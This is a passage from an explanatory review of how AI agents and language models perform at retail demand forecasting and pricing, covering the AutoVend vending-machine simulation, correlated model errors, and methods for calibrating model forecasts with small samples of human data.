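*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how agents handle demand. In its 180-day simulation, one agent runs 20 vending machines in factories, universities, homes, offices and places such as hotels. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan (about $5,700) and chooses from 1,372 products. Orders take about three days to reach a shared warehouse, and moving goods from there into a machine costs 35 yuan per machine per day, regardless of how much is added. The agent's result is its cash plus its unexpired stock, valued at cost.

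Shi and colleagues built the simulated customers from six months of sales records covering 99 real machines. On eight weeks of held-back data, the simulation matched total sales to within 0.7%. Its typical error for a single machine in a single week was 47% of sales, compared with 56% for a forecast that carried forward the previous four weeks' sales. But Shi and colleagues did not test the customers' response to price against data. They set the elasticities themselves, at between 2.4 and 3.5 depending on the type of site.

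The study compared five models with a conventional program that estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales, orders by the newsvendor rule and tests small price changes. The last column of the table shows how much more gross profit the best prices would have earned with the same products and stock. The models' figures are averages of three runs.

| Operator | Final assets, in yuan | Shelf space filled | Stock wasted | Profit lost through pricing, in yuan per machine per day |
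|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 89% | 0.60% | 30.18 |
| Conventional program | 210,970 | 65% | 0.17% | 4.32 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 61% | 0.27% | 2.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 82% | 1.85% | 4.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 32% | 0.16% | 1.32 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 42% | 0.60% | 3.29 |

All the agents finished with more than they started with. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the conventional program in each of its three runs, and the other four models lost to the program in every run.

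Claude Sonnet 5.5 has excellent figures in the last two columns but earned little. It kept its machines about a third full, and a given machine was empty on a quarter of all days, so it had few goods to waste or misprice. GPT-6.1 Sol's pricing losses came to about 109,000 yuan over 20 machines and 180 days, more money than Claude Sonnet 5.5 had at the end, but it still won by a wide margin because its machines held plenty of things that people wanted.

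AutoVend reproduces the difficulty of learning from one's own sales. The agent never sees how many customers left without buying. Fuller machines also attract more customers, so an agent that stocks too little both hides demand and reduces it. Shi and colleagues compared days 16–45 with days 136–165 to see whether the agents improved with experience. Daily growth in assets fell in 13 of the 15 runs, even though several agents had become better at tasks such as avoiding waste. DeepSeek's gross profit rose, but extra warehouse and visit costs offset most of the gain. Weather, holidays and stock levels also differed between the two periods, so the comparison can't prove that the agents failed to learn.

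The logs contain several examples of agents that did not adjust:

- Kimi K3 ordered an identical bundle of 21 products six times between days 136 and 169. Some of them had no recorded sales in that period. For one such product, the warehouse already held 2,158 unexpired units when the agent ordered 80 more.
- On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 drew up 49 transfers to its machines, and the simulation rejected every one because those products were not in the warehouse. The agent had seen a total of 4,701 units there and had not checked which products they were.
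- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan to add four units to a campus machine that had earned 5.14 yuan since a visit the day before.
- GLM-5.3-Flash asked for four units when only three were left, corrected itself, and made the same four impossible requests five days later.

Of these, only the repeated bundle relates to demand, and even that case is ambiguous. Storing 2,158 units costs about 65 yuan a day, nearly as much as the 80 yuan in fixed daily fees for the whole network, so the order was clearly a mistake. But a product can't sell if it never leaves the warehouse, and in that case zero sales don't show whether customers want it. Shi and colleagues caution that the cases illustrate behavior but don't show how common it is or what it cost. They tested each model three times in one simulated world.

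They also scored the agents' decisions but not their demand estimates, so the results don't show whether any agent got stuck on a wrong price because its own sales kept confirming it. Simple arithmetic shows that this can happen, but the claim that AI shopkeepers do it is still only an argument.

### Losses, waste and neglected customers

Financial losses are the best documented harm, and so far they have been small. Anthropic lost money on metal cubes, and the real businesses on Make Me a Million-Bench each lost a few hundred dollars at most. Waste was also low in AutoVend, where no model threw away more than 2% of its stock by value on average. The weaker agents did badly mostly for other reasons, such as empty shelves, unsuitable products and costly visits. An agent with a bad forecast and no cap on its orders could waste far more, but that did not happen in these experiments.

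A less visible harm would fall on customers with unusual tastes. Suppose 5% of a shop's customers can eat only gluten-free snacks. A simulation in which every persona gives its group's typical answer forecasts no gluten-free sales, so the agent stocks none, and the sales records then show none sold. Prices could go wrong in the same way. Brand and colleagues' simulation greatly overstated how many poorer people would refuse to buy a laptop, and a shop that relied on it would stop trying to sell to them.

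This harm has been argued to exist but not observed. The closest measurement comes from AutoVend, whose agents often put products in the wrong places. GPT-6.1 Sol's assortments scored 7% below the best possible rearrangement of the same products among the machines, compared with 2.6% for the conventional program. These results reflect differences between types of site and don't measure effects on minorities within a site.

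Project Vend is a counterexample, because customers could write to the agent. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, the agent quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It also adopted another employee's suggestion to take pre-orders for special items. A shop that takes requests may serve unusual tastes better than one that stocks whatever sold best last month, if people know they can ask.

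### The same mistake in many shops

Forecasting errors matter more when many shops make them together. Imagine 100 shops that each need 100 units of a product, with a typical forecast error of 30 units. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the shops' combined order is typically off by 300 units out of 10,000. If every pair of shops has errors with a correlation of ρ, the typical error in the combined order is

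30 × √(100 × (1 + 99 × ρ))

This comes to about 990 units when ρ is only 0.1 and about 2,130 when it is 0.5. A wholesaler would see demand surge and then collapse, even though no shop had become worse at forecasting.

Shops that all consult the same AI model might well make the same mistakes. Anthropic warned in its first report that mishaps could cascade if agents built on similar models go wrong for similar reasons. Shared errors have been observed within one shop, where the manager had the same blind spots as Claudius.

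Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested whether models from different companies make similar errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose outcomes were all known by the end of 2025. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, with an average of 0.77. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters and concludes that consulting all three models is barely better than consulting one.

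The figure of 0.77 is less alarming than it looks, because the calculation subtracts the same outcome from every forecast. Whenever the answer is yes, every forecaster's error is negative, and whenever it is no, every error is positive. For forecasters who guess at random and independently,

correlation of errors = variance of outcomes ÷ (variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts)

If half the answers are yes, the variance of the outcomes is 0.25. If the guesses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance is 0.083. The errors of forecasters who guess independently and at random would then have a correlation of 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.083), or 0.75. The models did much better than random guessing, but a correlation near 0.77 does not by itself show that they share a bias. The fact that all three overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, is somewhat better evidence.

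Spiro also tested whether human forecasts had become more like the models' and found no clear evidence that they had. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved slightly toward the models' answers, but mainly because both were closer to what eventually happened. After Spiro allowed for that, the remaining shift was not statistically significant. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting a shift of the size it estimated, so it could have missed a small influence.

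In a second comparison, the crowd's errors across five topics closely resembled the models' before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterward the correlation was −0.28, but the change was not statistically significant, and five topics are too few to make much of it. Spiro thinks the models had absorbed biases that people already had.

Metaculus forecasters are also unusual. Their average squared error, the standard score for probability forecasts, was about half the best model's, so they had little reason to copy a model's forecasts. A shop owner with no record of past forecasts might defer to a model more readily.

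Spiro's questions all concern events, not how many people will buy something. Evidence that different models make the same errors about products is mixed. The models in Kireyev's hotel test favored different chains, so shops that use different models may misjudge brands in different ways, a protection that shops lose if they all use the same model.

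## Correcting forecasts with a small amount of human data

Calibration uses a small sample of people's answers to measure how a model's answers differ from them. The forecaster can then apply the same correction to people and products that nobody has surveyed. Calibration can remove errors that all models share, and that therefore remain after switching to another model.

### Learning how the model differs from people

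Calibration starts with some questions that both people and the language model have answered. From these, a statistical model estimates

P(human choice | product features, model's choice)

This is the chance that a person picks each option, given the options' features and the language model's pick. The forecaster then asks only the language model many more questions and converts each answer into these chances.

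Suppose the model predicts whether each of 100 surveyed people will buy a snack. Of those it marks as buyers, 50% buy one, and of those it marks as non-buyers, 10% do. If it then marks 60% of people in an unsurveyed town as buyers, the corrected forecast is that 34% will buy a snack (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%).

Treating the model's answers as extra respondents does not work. If 34% of 50 surveyed people in the town would buy, and the forecaster adds 1,000 simulated answers, 60% of them yes, the pooled figure is 59%. Adding more simulated answers moves it closer to 60%.

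When the goal is to estimate an average, the gain from calibration depends on how well the model predicts individuals. Zhang and colleagues cite a related method, prediction-powered inference, which takes the model's average over a large group and adds the average gap between people and model in the small sample. If the forecaster gives the model's answers the best possible weight and can simulate as many extra people as needed,

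value of the human sample = number of human answers ÷ (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the model's answers and the same people's real ones. At an r of 0.7, 100 human answers are worth about 196. At 0.20, the average for digital twins across 164 outcomes, they are worth about 104.

### Vaccines and sports cars

*Large Language Models for Market Research* applies the correction, which it calls data augmentation, to conjoint analysis. The data came from a July 2020 survey in which 1,971 American adults each made five choices between hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. The vaccines differed in seven features, such as efficacy, side effects and country of origin.

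The researchers drew samples of 50 to 200 choices, made by 10 to 40 people, and had OpenAI models answer the same questions. They trained a small neural network to predict each person's choice from the vaccines' features and the OpenAI model's choice. Next, they had the OpenAI model answer 1,000 more questions, converted its answers into probabilities and estimated the part-worths, the value people place on each feature. They measured the average percentage error of these estimates against the part-worths from the full survey.

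The table shows results for GPT-4o after fine-tuning on 50 real choices. The first three result columns give the change in error, in percentage points, compared with using the small human sample alone, so negative numbers are improvements. The last two columns show the share of human choices the corrected method saved while reaching the same accuracy.

| Human choices | Model's answers alone | Pooled with human answers | Corrected | Choices saved | Choices saved, nine other set-ups |
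|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +4.8 | +3.2 | −16.7 | 79.8% | 72% to 79% |
| 100 | +11.6 | +8.0 | −9.6 | 58.0% | 43% to 54% |
| 150 | +17.2 | +12.5 | −4.8 | 50.2% | 28% to 42% |
| 200 | +17.9 | +11.3 | −3.4 | 24.9% | −4% to 15% |

The headline range in *Large Language Models for Market Research*, 24.9% to 79.8%, comes from the fine-tuned model at the largest and smallest sample sizes. OpenAI funded the work.

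A saving of 79.8% means that 50 real choices were enough where about 250 would otherwise be needed. That saves 40 respondents, or $2,000 at the $50 per person the researchers assume. With 200 choices, the saving is about 13 respondents, or $660. If the 50 choices used for fine-tuning were collected in addition to the small sample, the savings fall to about 60% with 50 choices and 6% with 200.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the language model. The researchers argue that a model cannot see a person's thoughts, so its choice adds no information about the person's choice beyond what the features already provide. Its value must then lie in making the pattern easier to learn from a few examples. But at 50 choices the saving was between 72% and 80% for every model and prompt, even though the quality of the uncorrected answers varied widely. Fifty choices are very few for estimating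 11 part-worths, and a neural network that smooths its predictions might reduce the error without GPT-4o. Running the same correction with random answers in place of the model's would show how much the model contributes.

A second study tested the method on 200 people choosing between sports cars, where taste matters more. Compared with using 50 human choices alone, adding GPT-4o's uncorrected choices raised the error by 421 points, while adding the corrected choices lowered it by 26. The savings ranged from 5% to 60%, and with 200 human choices, seven of the ten set-ups showed no statistically significant saving.

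### A delivery trial in a tenth of the regions

Agentic Economic Modeling, the method Zhang and colleagues tested on Amazon data, uses the same correction and extends it to cases where nobody recorded individual choices. They began with a conjoint survey in which customers chose among four online stores with different delivery terms and one physical store. For one test product, they fitted the correction using 10% of the respondents.

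Compared with using the 10% of human data alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's uncorrected choices raised the error in the part-worths by 0.1 points. Pooling them with the human data lowered it by 8.4 points, so pooling is not always harmful. Correcting the choices lowered the error by 16.6 points, and a small Qwen model fine-tuned on 1,300 other products lowered it by 16.5 points after correction. Zhang and colleagues do not give the starting error, so the proportion removed is unknown.

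The survey also showed that a person's earlier choices helped Claude predict their answers more than details such as age and education did. Claude matched 42.8% of people's choices with no personal information, 42.4% with those details, and 52.4% with seven of the person's earlier choices in the prompt.

The regional trial was harder. Amazon had added new features to its fast delivery options in only some areas, which reduced the share of orders with same-day delivery by 0.60 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues simulated the trial with more than 17,000 personas choosing delivery options for real past orders. Since they had only each area's overall shares, they gave every combination of persona and order a weight and adjusted the weights until the weighted choices matched the real shares in 10% of the areas. They then applied the weights to the other 90%. For comparison, they trained a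 model that corrects each choice separately and averages the results.

| Source of the estimate | Change in the same-day share, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Model's uncorrected choices | −3.50 |
| Human data from 10% of areas | −0.57 ± 0.27 |
| Correction by weights, other 90% of areas | −0.65 ± 0.10 |
| Correction of each choice, other 90% of areas | −0.39 ± 0.09 |
| Real trial, other 90% of areas | −0.60 ± 0.09 |
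| Real trial, all areas | −0.60 ± 0.08 |

The uncorrected choices overstated the effect almost sixfold. The weights brought the estimate to within 0.05 points of the truth. The human data from 10% of the areas came within 0.03 points on their own, though this was partly luck, given their wide margin of error.

The correction's main benefit is a narrower margin of error, but the company can trust that margin only if the weights also suit the other areas. The margin doesn't account for that risk. Zhang and colleagues calculated it by redrawing the personas and areas 20 times and refitting, which captures chance variation but not the error from choosing the wrong type of correction. The choice-by-choice correction, for example, gives the wrong answer with an equally narrow margin.

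### Weights and scales fitted to past sales

Huang and Wang's virtual population, the simulation of H&M shoppers with GPT-5-mini, calibrates against sales instead of survey answers. It has 50 personas, which come from grouping real customers by age, purchase frequency, usual price and favorite category. For each persona, product and price, the model gives a probability of buying. Four sets of numbers then turn these probabilities into a sales forecast:

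- The number of shoppers who see the product each day converts a probability into units sold.
- The persona weights repair the mix of customers, for example if the model's bargain hunters are too numerous.
- The weight on an extra persona who never buys repairs the assumption that everyone who sees a product is interested in it.
- An intercept, a, and a slope, b, repair the probabilities themselves.

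The last step works on log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of buying divided by the chance of not buying:

corrected log-odds = a + b × model's log-odds

A negative intercept lowers every probability, which helps if the simulated shoppers buy too often. A slope below 1 shrinks the differences between products, personas and prices, and a slope above 1 enlarges them. The table applies invented values of a and b to GPT-5-mini's answers about the jeans, at the lowest and highest prices.

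| | Buys at $11.99 | Buys at $19.99 | Approximate price elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 95% | 64% | −0.8 |
| a = −4, b = 1 | 26% | 3% | −4.1 |
| a = −4, b = 0.5 | 7% | 2% | −2.2 |

Raising the price increases revenue in the first case and reduces it in the other two. The fitted intercept and slope can therefore decide the pricing advice, and Huang and Wang fit them to past sales, where discounts on unpopular clothes obscure the effect of price. The slope must also be positive, which preserves the model's ranking. If the model predicts that one persona buys more as the price rises, as GPT-4o-mini did with groceries, the correction cannot reverse that.

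The intercept and slope also slightly improved the forecast of the whole range of possible sales, not just the average. The score for the 40 held-out products (lower is better) was 1.00 with the weights alone, 0.99 with the simpler statistical model and 0.94 with the intercept and slope.

For the pricing test, Huang and Wang fitted the simulator to 60 products and treated it as the truth. They used it to generate artificial sales for 25 more products, refitted the simulator to a sample of these sales, and used the result to price the remaining 15. With about 73 artificial sales records, the chosen prices earned over 90% of the best possible expected revenue. When the goal was to maximize average revenue in the worst quarter of outcomes, the prices achieved 87% of the best possible result. The test measures how quickly the method can recover its own assumptions. It is also hard to tell whether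 90% is good without the score of a simple rule, such as always charging the middle price.

### Turning written answers into ratings

A forecaster can sometimes reduce errors by changing the question, for example by describing the design of a price experiment to the model. Semantic similarity rating changes the question for ratings on a five-point scale. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method in a study of 57 Colgate-Palmolive surveys.

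The model plays a customer, looks at a product concept and writes a short reply about how likely it is to buy. Another program, an embedding model, turns the reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for five reference statements, or anchors, one for each rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The method measures how similar the reply is to each anchor and spreads the reply over the scale:

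share for a rating = (similarity to its anchor − lowest similarity) ÷ sum of these differences over all five ratings

If the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.72 and 0.70, the shares are 0%, 7%, 17%, 41% and 34%. Without subtracting the lowest similarity, the shares would be nearly equal, because statements about buying have similar embeddings.

Maier and colleagues scored the results in two ways. Similarity of spread is 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative shares of simulated and real ratings, so 1 is a perfect match. The ranking score is the correlation between the simulated and real average ratings across the 57 products, as a percentage of the correlation between two random halves of the human respondents. For example, if the simulated and real averages had a correlation of 0.63 and the two halves had a correlation of 0.7, the score would be 90%.

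| Method | Similarity of spread | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o gives a number | 0.26 | 80% |
| GPT-4o writes a reply, then rates it | 0.72 | 85% |
| GPT-4o with semantic similarity | 0.88 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with semantic similarity, no demographic details | 0.91 | 50% |

When GPT-4o gave a number, it nearly always answered 3, while most people answered 4 or 5. The matching spread in the fourth row is weak evidence because the average product scored 4.0 and the products' averages differed by only about 0.1. A simulation that rates every product highly would get the spread right but help little in choosing which one to launch. The ranking score is more impressive. Semantic similarity scored 88%, while a conventional classifier trained on half of the surveys scored 65% on the other half.

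Maier and colleagues say the method needs no training data, but they tuned the anchors by hand on the same 57 surveys and acknowledge that those anchors might not suit other surveys. When they wrote new anchors for a question about the product's relevance, the ranking score was 82%, below the 91% the model achieved by rating its own written replies.

Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, found that the accuracy of semantic similarity ratings depends heavily on how the anchors are worded. Anchors that describe everyday behavior did 29 points better than anchors in formal jargon. The method gave the exact rating in 65% to 67% of cases, or 77% with OpenAI's embedding model. Claude and GPT-4o, asked to rate the text directly, did so in 87% and 83% of cases. In another experiment with 345 cases, the language model's ratings had a quarter of the error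 variance of the semantic similarity ratings but were biased in one direction. Vera Pichardo concludes that semantic similarity's advantage is its independence from the model that wrote the text, not accuracy.

The formula for the shares also matters. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) used the method on 15 models that answered 885 questions from a panel of leading economists. The models chose "strongly agree" 0.1% of the time, compared with 13.1% for the economists, yet their written reasoning implied much stronger convictions. Gürdal and Torul's formula gives far more weight to the nearest anchor. With the five similarities in the example, it would put 88% on a rating of 4 and 12% on 5. They report that moderate changes to this weighting do not affect their main findings. They list as a limitation that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the anchors and was also one of the models tested.

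The formula can produce a realistic spread of ratings even when the replies don't vary. If 1,000 personas all wrote the reply in the example, the original method would still put 34% of ratings at 5, 41% at 4 and 17% at 3.

### What calibration cannot repair

A correction assumes that the model will be wrong in the new market in the same way as in the old one. In the snack example, if only 30% of the people marked as buyers in the new town would buy, the true share is 22%, and the corrected forecast of 34% is still too high. The vaccine study avoided this problem because its small and large samples came from the same survey. A company can run into it by calibrating in spring and launching in winter, or by calibrating on regular customers and forecasting for new ones.

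In the delivery trial, a correction quickly went out of date. After the first week, real customers' use of same-day delivery had fallen by 0.37 points. The weighting correction, fitted to that week, estimated a drop of 0.41 points, but the real drop over the full trial was 0.60. Zhang and colleagues point out that their method does not model change over time. With only one day of human data, the corrected estimate was a drop of 0.24 points, and the range in the published paper, 0.22 to 0.26, was narrow but excluded the real effect. Another version of the paper omits the range because nobody can resample the first day of a trial.

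Calibration also cannot supply variety that the simulation lacks. If the model gives the same answer for everyone, the correction can only repeat what the human sample already showed. Reweighting the personas cannot add a kind of customer that none of them resembles, and matching the real share of each answer, one question at a time, still left many real respondents without a close simulated counterpart. The human data can have gaps as well. The vaccine study left out people who rejected every vaccine, since many public chatbots would not make that choice, so its correction cannot estimate how many people would refuse vaccination.

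Forecasts are hardest to correct for new kinds of product. Huang and Wang's simulator learned from some trousers and forecast others, all among the 100 best sellers that had sold at five or more prices. The test does not show whether the same weights would work for a product nobody has sold before. Brand and colleagues found that fine-tuning on laptops made most estimates for tablets worse. Semantic similarity rating does not need past sales, but Maier and colleagues suspect that it works for toothpaste because the model's training data includes many discussions of such products, and they do not expect it to work where such text is scarce.

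### Testing a correction

A test of the correction should match how the company will use the forecast. If the company will forecast people it has not surveyed, it should fit the correction on some respondents and test it on others. If it will forecast new products, it should leave whole products out of the fitting data and test on those, because a correction fitted to a product's data can encode that product's popularity. If it will forecast future sales, it should fit on earlier months and test on later ones.

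| Method | Tested on new people | Tested on new products | Tested on a later period | Compared with human data alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Yes | No | No | More accurate, mostly with small samples |
| Agentic Economic Modeling, delivery trial | Yes, in new areas | No | Yes, and missed a third of the effect | Similar estimate, narrower margin |
| Virtual population | No | Yes | No | Slightly better than a statistical model of the same sales |
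| Semantic similarity rating | No | No, because the anchors were tuned on the same surveys | No | Ranked products better than a classifier trained on half the surveys |

The most important comparison is between the corrected forecast and the human data alone, because the company has already paid for those answers. A company that smooths its corrected forecast should smooth the human-only estimate in the same way, or it may credit the language model with an improvement that comes from the smoothing. In the delivery trial, the correction fitted to the first week missed the full effect by 0.19 points, while the first week's human data missed it by 0.23. The correction cut the uncorrected model's error by more than 90%, but its skill relative to the human data alone was 1 − 0.19 ÷ 0.23, or about 0.17.

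Testing a correction also uses up human answers. With 100 held-out respondents, the random error in a share near 50% is about 5 percentage points, so the test can detect a forecast that is 20 points off but cannot distinguish a 2-point error from a 4-point one. A company that can afford only 100 answers has to choose between fitting a correction and finding out whether it works.
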